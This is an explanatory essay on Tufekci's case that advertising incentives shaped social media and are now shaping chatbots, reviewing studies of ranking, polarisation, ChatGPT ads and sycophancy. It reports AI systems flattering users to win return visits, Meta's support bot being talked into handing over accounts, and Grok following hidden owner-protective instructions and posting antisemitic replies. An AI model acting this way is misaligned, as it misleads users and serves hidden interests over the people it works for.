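# Zeynep Tufekci on how the tech industry's business models shape AI

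## Her argument about advertising-funded social media

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist who studies how new technologies change politics and public life. She worked as a computer programmer before turning to social science, and is now a professor of sociology and public affairs at Princeton and an opinion writer for the New York Times. Her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about protest movements that organise online, and she was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2022 for her commentary on COVID-19. According to her Princeton profile, *Zeynep Tufekci*, she also directs a research lab on AI and society and is writing a book on the social implications of AI.

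Tufekci argues that the commercial pressures that shaped social media are now shaping AI. She bases this on an account of social media that she developed over about ten years, starting with political campaigns. In *Beware the Big Data Campaign*, published in November 2012 shortly after Barack Obama's re-election, Tufekci (2012) described how his campaign had given each potential swing-state voter four scores. These estimated how likely the person was to support Obama, how likely they were to vote, how easily a nudge would get an unreliable supporter to the polls, and how far a conversation on a given issue might persuade them. Opponents can rebut a misleading television advertisement because everyone sees it, but a misleading email reaches only the people most likely to open it, so nobody else can check it. Tufekci feared that the campaign's methods would manipulate voters more effectively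 and favour the richer side, though she did not accuse the Obama campaign of misleading anyone.

The op-ed brought her wide attention as an academic critic of data collection by Facebook and other companies, according to a profile excerpted by MediaWell, a Social Science Research Council site. Benjamin Mako Hill raised an early objection in a comment under *My NYT Op-Ed*, her post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that he was not "completely convinced" that data-driven persuasion worked much better than the old mass-media kind. The size of the effects remains the hardest question for her argument.

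### From advertisers to harm

An advertising-funded platform is free or cheap for users, and advertisers pay to reach them. Tufekci's (2016) *Daedalus* essay, *As the Pirates Become CEOs*, described how a small number of these platforms had replaced the decentralised early internet. In *We Pay an Ugly Cost for Ads on Twitter*, a Times column published the week after Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, she argued that advertisers are "the true customers" of these platforms and that they are buying users' attention and data.

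A platform that holds people's attention longer can sell more advertising, so companies tune their design and their ranking systems (the software that chooses and orders posts) for engagement. Engagement is the time and activity users give a product, measured by clicks, replies, session length and return visits. People are strongly loyal to their own group and strongly suspicious of others, and stirring up that rivalry is a good way to keep them on the site. Tufekci compares the result to a football stadium, where fans bond by yelling at the other side. Divisive posts therefore do well, as do warm, affirming posts that bind a group together, and she regards the two as closely linked.

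Because advertisers want to reach the right people, platforms collect what they can about each user and build models that predict interests and vulnerabilities. Tufekci points out that a system that can find people open to changing their nutritional supplements can also find women who may be pregnant and seeking abortions.

The last step in her argument is that digital advertising earns too little per user to be profitable without hundreds of millions or even billions of users. Platforms therefore expand into countries where they can make little money, and they have historically paid too little attention to what happens there. Her example is Myanmar, where a UN investigator found in 2018 that people had used Facebook to fuel ethnic hatred. Facebook had millions of Burmese-speaking users at the time but few employees who spoke the language.

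None of these steps requires bad intentions, and Tufekci holds that business structures matter more than what executives say they want. She also does not expect advertisers to police the platforms. She writes that they would flee the worst hate speech, but might also dislike a platform where people organise for a large rise in corporate taxes.

### Persuasion architecture

In her 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, Tufekci described what advertising-funded companies build as "persuasion architecture", meaning an environment arranged to steer people's choices. She began with the supermarket checkout, where shops put sweets at the eye level of small children so that the children will pester their parents. A checkout has room for only a few products, and every customer sees the same ones, but an online company can fit the arrangement to each person's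 weaknesses, on a private screen, for billions of people at once.

Tufekci used airline tickets to Las Vegas as an example of how ads are matched to people. Marketers once guessed at likely buyers, such as men aged 25 to 35 or retired couples. A machine-learning system instead finds patterns in large amounts of data about past buyers and scores new people by how closely they resemble those buyers. The engineers who run the system cannot say which patterns it uses. Tufekci gave the hypothetical case of a system that picks up the onset of mania in people with bipolar disorder, who tend to overspend and gamble in that phase. She added that a computer scientist had told her he could detect mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared, and had decided not to publish.

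Tufekci also cited an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million people in the United States during the 2010 midterm elections. Some saw a plain notice that it was election day, and others saw the notice with small pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". By her account, the version with pictures, shown once, brought out 340,000 additional voters, a figure the researchers checked against voter rolls, and a repeat in 2012 brought out 270,000. She noted that about 100,000 votes had decided the 2016 presidential election.

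By her figures, that is roughly one extra voter for every 180 people in the experiment. The effect on each person was tiny, and the total was large only because Facebook was so large. The result partly answers Hill's doubt, but the experiment measured turnout after a neutral civic message. Tufekci asked whether Facebook could turn out only one party's supporters, but gave no evidence that this had happened. She also told her audience that either advertising on Facebook does not work, and the company is a half-trillion-dollar con, or its power of influence is of great concern. But advertising that persuades one person in 200 to buy shoes can be very profitable without changing most people's politics.

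### What she would change

In 2012 Tufekci wanted campaigns to put every message in a public database, and she wanted rules on political access to commercial data. By 2018 she was criticizing the business model itself. In a Wired essay that December, she wrote that the same fundamental model drove Facebook, Google and Twitter and had grown more pernicious, and she asked whether things had to be this way. In another Wired essay that year, *It's the (Democracy-Poisoning) Golden Age of Free Speech*, she argued that the United States could legislate on data collection and the channelling of attention, just as it had outlawed lead in paint and limited how far a phone company could surveil its customers. She also made much smaller proposals, suggesting in *YouTube Has a Video for That*, a 2019 column for Scientific American, that schools could ask for laptops without YouTube, or at least without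 its recommendations.

In the 2022 column, Tufekci defended paying for services. Critics had ridiculed Musk's plan to charge Twitter users fees, and she replied that advertising-funded sites are not free either, since the price of a can of soda includes the cost of its advertising. She pointed to large newspapers, including the Times, that increasingly rely on subscriptions. She thought payment alone was not enough and called for a mix of regulation, different business models, industry self-regulation and action by citizens.

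### The YouTube claim

Tufekci's best-known application of this argument, to YouTube, is also the one researchers have tested most directly. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) recalled that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check quotations, YouTube began to autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, which led to left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Her explanation was that Google earns more the longer people stay, and that its software had detected people's attraction to content more extreme than what they started with.

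Tufekci called this a suspicion and wrote that good data was hard to come by. She cited a Wall Street Journal investigation, done with former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot, as a first hint of confirmation. In a Fortune report, *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called her exercise unscientific but noted that the Journal had reached similar conclusions.

Researchers still dispute whether the recommendations grow more extreme as a viewer follows them. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) simulated journeys through the network of recommended videos, using "alt-right" channels as a proxy for extreme content. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reports that one large audit from the same period showed how recommendations could put users on a path to extremist material, while Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019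 that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream channels. Tufekci got more support from *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), whose title adds a question mark to her headline. The study used automated accounts to follow "up next" videos and found that the recommendations became more ideologically biased along the way.

Unlike people, however, an automated account clicks on whatever comes next. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) tracked real viewers. Videos from channels it classed as "alternative" made up 3% of views, and videos from extremist channels 0.5%. Recommendations to either kind appeared mostly beside videos of the same kind. People already watching an extremist channel did favour recommendations to extremist or alternative videos, which made up 54.3% of the recommendations they saw there and 73.8% of those they followed. People watching anything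 else almost never followed a recommendation to such a video. Most of the audience for these videos came through subscriptions and links on other sites.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked what the same person would have watched without making any choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them consumers of far-right content, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had chosen, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top "up next" suggestion. On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the real user, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The videos these bots watched did not become more extreme over time.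 When a bot switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they persisted on the homepage.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step into extremism. They are weaker evidence about what Tufekci saw on her own screen, because the histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019. Users' choices also partly reflect earlier recommendations, so the effects of choice and recommendation can't be cleanly separated. But YouTube kept selling advertising after 2019. If its recommendations now pull heavy partisans towards the centre, then an advertising-funded model does not by itself produce a radicalising recommender.

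### What engagement ranking selects

The evidence for her claim that divisive content does better is stronger for social media feeds. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. Their data were correlational, and they could not tell what the platforms' algorithms contributed.

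Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, isolated the effect of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged every post. Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread, on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. After reading the ranked posts, users felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side, which is close to the pairing of division and affirmation that Tufekci describes. They also rated the political posts in the ranked feed as less worth seeing than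 those in the chronological feed.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, found a similar gap on X, formerly Twitter. Among 715 American users, posts from the accounts they followed tended to match their stated values, but posts promoted by the algorithm tended to conflict with them, more so for Democrats than for Republicans. A likely reason is that people often reply to argue, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

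Research by Milli and colleagues complicates Tufekci's remedy. When they re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A service that answers to its users rather than to advertisers might therefore be calmer but just as tribal.

### What feeds do to attitudes

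Divisive posts do the damage she describes only if they change the people who read them, and this is the part of her argument that research has challenged most. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of large numbers of users. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a few months, removed reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources, or took out political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did make people use the platforms less, which supports Tufekci's claim that ranking raises engagement.

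Milli and colleagues note that those experiments, which changed only some users' feeds, cannot show how ranking affects what everybody chooses to post. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, identified another limit, which is that turning off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from chronological to ranked became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Users who moved the other way did not shift back. They had begun to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither move changed affective polarization,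 the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one.

Tufekci expects ranking to reward conflict on every side, so her mechanism does not predict a rightward shift without more polarization. Yet Twitter's own researchers had seen a similar tilt before Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared ranked feeds with those of nearly two million daily users whom the company kept on a chronological feed, and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

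Experiments that change which posts people see, rather than switching ranking off, have shifted polarization slightly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports the effect in a controlled setting. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 users. After a week, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Neither group's engagement changed significantly. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is evidence against the idea that platforms need hostility to hold attention.

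Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over the six months around the 2024 election. They tried five alternative rankings, most of which promoted posts likely to bridge political divides or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points out of 100, roughly the amount it had grown over two and a half years of rising polarization. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and their support for partisan violence did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might see larger effects in either direction. Still, the loss of time looks small enough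 for an advertising-funded company to accept. That weakens the claim that advertising forces platforms to run hostile feeds, but it doesn't explain why they have not switched.

Each of these experiments compared one way of choosing posts or videos with another on a platform that sells advertising, and none changed how the platform was funded. Tufekci's claim that subscriptions would produce a healthier service therefore remains an inference, and a subscription business also has reasons to keep its customers coming back. The experiments also do not test her points about surveillance and scale. Nearly all the participants were Americans, using platforms in the language and market the platforms' owners know best, whereas the gravest harm in her account happened in Myanmar.

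## Will chatbots be paid for by attention?

Tufekci applied her argument to chatbots on 2 December 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Nearly 10,000 people attended, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). Yin, who took notes in the audience, reports in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* that Tufekci said coding agents (AI systems that write and run software largely on their own) would not earn enough to justify AI companies' valuations. She said the companies would therefore turn to advertising, product placement and affiliate sales (commissions when users buy something the company recommended), and would build chatbots to hold users' attention and win their trust.

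This forecast rests on Yin's notes. Tufekci's abstract for the talk, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, does not mention advertising, and according to Ingram's *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, only attendees can watch the conference's video. She gave a lecture under the same title in London on 4 June 2026, and a full recording of it exists. The written accounts of that lecture, King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) and the Fulbright Commission's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), do not mention advertising either. The wording of the forecast is Yin's, but the gist is probably right, because it fits what Tufekci had written about social media for years.

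She expects the result to be worse than social media. A platform such as Facebook chooses among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own words for one user at a time. It says "I", tries to please, and gives all the signals of sincerity without being sincere. People tend to see humanity in anything that talks, and according to Yin, Tufekci expects them to ask chatbots what to think about the news, immigration and politics. Whoever controls the answers would then have a tool for propaganda. Elon University's *Zeynep Tufekci encourages Elon students to ask ‘tough questions’ about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she said in a lecture the following March that people do not yet have the concepts to understand millions of others talking to a machine that speaks like a human.

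The rest of the keynote was about what she calls artificial good-enough intelligence, meaning AI that changes society because it is cheap, fast and adequate at scale, whether or not it outdoes humans. She described a language model as a "plausibility engine", which produces the likeliest-seeming answer with no internal means of telling whether it is correct. Many institutions depend on certain things being hard to do. An employer reads a tailored cover letter as a sign of interest because writing one used to take an evening. She argued that once AI makes such things easy, people lose their usual proofs of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. Klenske (2025) reports in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* that she told radiologists the same week that with school essays "the pain is the point". She also warned that people who can no longer tell what is real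 may demand mass surveillance.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

The first part of the forecast came true within seven weeks. It was fairly easy to predict, since Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus chatbot already carried ads, as Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* points out. But OpenAI had seemed reluctant. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) cites both that remark and internal OpenAI documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

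On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it said that ads would appear below answers, carry a label and have no influence on what the chatbot wrote. Advertisers would never see or buy conversations, and users could switch off personalization. Ads would not run near topics such as health or politics, or be shown to people who were under 18 or whom the company predicted to be. OpenAI also wrote that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, which directly denies the second part of Tufekci's forecast.

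OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. People on the free tier can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the day the test began, after two years as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she objected to ads in ChatGPT but not to ads as such, since models are expensive to run. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* quotes her as saying that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears,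 relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She feared that advertising built on those disclosures could manipulate them. Tufekci's worry about false sincerity is similar, though Hitzig had seen the business from inside.

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Within six weeks it had more than 600 advertisers and an annualized run rate (recent income scaled up to a full year) above $100 million, according to *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a June 2026 commentary by Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel. The rate reached $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that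 the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this pace may not last. In August, several advertising agencies complained that their ChatGPT ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

OpenAI projects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, so even the December pace of $2 billion a year would be less than a tenth of the total. That is under $2 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96. Tufekci's old point that digital advertising needs enormous scale seems to hold here too. The low revenue per user also gives OpenAI a reason to show more ads or target them better.

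Other companies have split over advertising. Brady and Finkel write that Google has told advertisers it plans to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot, and that Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target ads on its other services. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads but dropped them in February 2026. *The Price Of Answers* reports that the company told the Financial Times that users will keep paying only if they believe they are getting the best possible answer.

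### What the advertisers pay for

Tufekci's account of social media depends on a link between users' time and advertising money, and that link is weaker for ChatGPT. Advertisers in most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A company paid this way earns most when users are about to buy something, much like search engines, which grew rich by sending people to other sites. A two-hour conversation about loneliness earns little, particularly if OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about mental health.

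Some of the incentive to hold users' attention remains. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day is more likely to be using it when choosing a mattress, and personal conversations help the company target ads. In January, OpenAI described ads based on the current conversation. By August, its system could also use a person's broader activity in ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. Tufekci's point about trust also applies however long sessions last, because a recommendation is worth more to an advertiser when the user trusts its source.

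OpenAI's main defence is that advertising cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. Its system turns a conversation into search queries and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find related ads. A language model trained for the purpose also processes the chat to select candidate ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that all of this runs separately from the software that writes the reply. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that an auction helps decide which ad appears. The separation is a real barrier to the crudest abuse, in which an advertiser pays for a favourable answer, but OpenAI could weaken it. A newsletter from the technology non-profit Project Liberty cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI staff had debated giving sponsored results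 preferential treatment, and OpenAI says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users.

Brady and Finkel think the defence misses the point even if the barrier holds. A company that depends on advertising tends to choose designs that bring people back, and designs that challenge people rarely do that. So the answers could change without any advertiser intervening, because the company decides which version of the model to release.

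### Flattery and return visits

OpenAI made a choice of this kind before it sold any ads. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that November that this version had done well in tests because users were more likely to return to it daily, and that OpenAI had overruled staff who found it too flattering. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent doesn't rule out optimizing for daily return visits, so this could happen again.

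Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is hard to remove partly because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is the strongest evidence for Tufekci's mechanism, because it shows experimentally that the same behaviour can increase users' trust and willingness to return while doing harm.

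Evidence about heavy use is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a pair of studies. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot, whichever group they were in, tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence and less time socialising. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

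The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in over 3 million conversations. They were rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of them. This suggests that most people are not bonding with their chatbots, but even one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users is now 1.2 million people. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI cut safety testing short to prioritize engagement.

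None of these studies compared a chatbot that sells ads with one that doesn't. ChatGPT was already flattering users when most of its revenue came from subscriptions, which suggests that advertising may strengthen the incentive but did not create it. This counts somewhat against Tufekci's preference for paid services. More recent work suggests that developers can reduce flattery. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, and the agents succeeded with sycophancy, among others. A company might still hesitate to use such a method if it reduced the number of daily users.

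### The case for ads, and for doing without them

The best argument for advertising is that most people will not or cannot pay for a chatbot. Someone has to cover the cost of serving more than a billion users, and OpenAI's opt-out shows that the alternative to ads on a free tier is a tighter limit on messages. Ads also fund access in countries where $8 a month is a lot of money. Users can punish a company that abuses this arrangement by leaving, since switching chatbots is easier than leaving a social network where all their friends are. *Atlas survey* (laoujin, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust the answers less. OpenAI reports that ads have had no effect on its measures of trust so far, though it chose those measures and publishes few details.

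Chatbots may also be better for politics than feeds are. Brady and Finkel cite a Financial Times article with evidence that language models favour mainstream science and scholarship, whereas social platforms reward outrage. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their belief with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Brady and Finkel reply that researchers had instructed that chatbot to argue back with evidence, which a product built for engagement would avoid. That objection to the experiment is fair, but it applies less to the Financial Times evidence, which concerned ordinary models. Their prediction that ads will make chatbots confirm people's political grievances is still untested.

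The other objection to Tufekci's forecast is that someone other than advertisers can pay. Hitzig suggested charging businesses that use AI for valuable work and spending the proceeds on free access for everyone else. Anthropic, whose Claude chatbot carries no ads, is the best test of whether business customers and subscribers can support a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Much of what Anthropic sells is coding, so Tufekci's claim that coding agents could not earn enough looks much weaker than it did when she made it.

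Fortune's other figures support her argument. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the one before, and it mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss is only about 3% of revenue, which a growing company can easily bear. The bigger concern is its future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic will pay over a number of years and expects to be much larger by then, but its quarter-over-quarter growth had already slowed to 47%, from 144%. If growth stalls while those payments come due, a company with millions of free users will find it hard to turn down advertising revenue.

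### How much paid work can AI do?

The need for ads therefore depends partly on how much work businesses will pay for AI to do. Tufekci addressed this in *The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact*, a New York Times essay of 30 June 2026, which Simanaitis quotes at length in *DR. ZEYNEP TUFEKCI CLARIFIES A.I*. She argued that language models can only estimate which answers are probable, so they can reliably automate only work that a machine can check, such as code that either runs or fails. She wrote that an "overwhelming number of jobs" are different, including those of surgeons, customer service staff and fourth-grade teachers. In her London lecture that month, she called AI "a useful toaster" that is being sold to people as "a human on a chip".

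Her main example was Meta's support chatbot. At the end of May, instructions spread on Telegram for getting the bot to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, which let the attacker reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images then appeared on the Obama White House account. The hackers simply asked the bot for access, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and Tufekci puts the number of stolen accounts at more than 20,000. She saw this as the technology working as designed. But Meta had also let the bot change account details without checking who was asking, and human support staff fall for similar tricks. Either a better model or an ordinary identity check would have helped.

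Evidence from later in the year only partly fits her dividing line. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which calls for some judgement, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models, which a machine can test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 recruited experts, although a computer could score the results. Models do worse when only expert opinion can settle the matter. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two AI safety proposals at a time, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated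 77% for humans.

Medicine is moving more cautiously past the limit Tufekci sets for AI. Since October, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose from a short list of creams and gels, and a doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. No automatic test can check whether such a prescription is right, so the state has kept the job narrow and has people check the results. Many employers could do the same with work that Tufekci considers out of reach for AI.

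If Tufekci is right about the limits of automation, businesses will buy less of it and AI companies will need advertisers more. But her idea of good-enough intelligence suggests that businesses will buy it anyway, because companies adopt technology when it is cheap and adequate, often before it is reliable. Meta, for example, gave its support desk to a chatbot that could not do the job safely.

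## How much power a few companies would hold

Tufekci argues that AI makes it cheap to control people, which helps employers and governments that are already powerful, whether or not they build AI. She also argues that the few companies that own popular chatbots will gain influence over what the public reads and believes.

### Cheap control

In GZERO Media's *Talking AI*, a 2023 interview with Ian Bremmer at the Paris Peace Forum, Tufekci says that people pay too much attention to whether AI will outdo humans and too little to what it lets corporations and governments do at scale. Her example is an employer that wants to find likely union organisers or whistle-blowers. Investigating one person used to cost perhaps $10,000, so employers rarely bothered. If a model can do it for 10 cents and is right 80% of the time, she says, employers will use it.

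For a company with 5,000 employees, that is $50 million compared with $500. But the cheap method makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose 100 of the employees are organisers or potential whistle-blowers, and the model classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 80 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 980 of the other 4,900. Only about one in 13 of the people flagged would be an organiser or potential whistle-blower.

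Tufekci thinks such errors won't stop anyone, because the price is so low. She may be right. The model has flagged about a fifth of the workforce, and that group includes 80% of the targets, so the employer could now investigate 1,060 people the old way for $10.6 million. It could also skip the investigation and quietly stop promoting all of them. The 980 innocent people in the group would then lose their chance of promotion, and most would never find out. Errors hurt an employer even less in hiring, where there is usually another applicant.

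An employer might even do this by accident. Tufekci describes a company that uses AI to hire and corrects it for racial and gender bias. The company asks for applicants who resemble its best performers, and the model screens out those prone to depression, though no one asked for that and no one notices. Laws against discrimination are hard to enforce when the employer doesn't know it is discriminating.

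Her figures are illustrative. She refers to studies in which AI inferred depression from Instagram posts when people looking at the same posts could not, but she names no employer that has looked for organisers this way. Whistle-blowing also depends heavily on what a person happens to witness, so 80% may be too high. Still, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the worry. Her fellow Times columnist Maureen Dowd quotes him as writing that a government might use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so.

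### Grok's hidden instructions

Tufekci's main evidence for the claim about belief is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In May 2025 Musk shared a video of a procession of crosses, captioned as representing murdered white farmers in South Africa. When a user asked about it, Grok largely debunked the idea of a "white genocide", citing a fall in attacks on farmers. That week it also began bringing up white genocide in response to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 one morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

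A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A language model produces a likely continuation of all the text in front of it, so changing one line of the prompt can change its answers to everyone at once. A newspaper owner who wanted the same effect would have to instruct dozens of journalists, any of whom could refuse or make the instructions public. Tufekci (2025), in *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk’s Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, treated the episode as a warning about this power. Conspiracy Watch, a French monitoring group, ran an excerpt with a summary that calls it "terrifying" that a single engineer might affect what millions of people take to be true.

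An earlier incident fits this worry better because Grok's instructions protected its owner. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that an xAI engineer said Musk was not involved and blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. xAI removed the instruction. After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

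The third incident came in July. Musk had asked his followers for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and many sent falsehoods. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Days later, a fake account with a Jewish surname celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok replied with antisemitic posts, recommended Adolf Hitler to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler".

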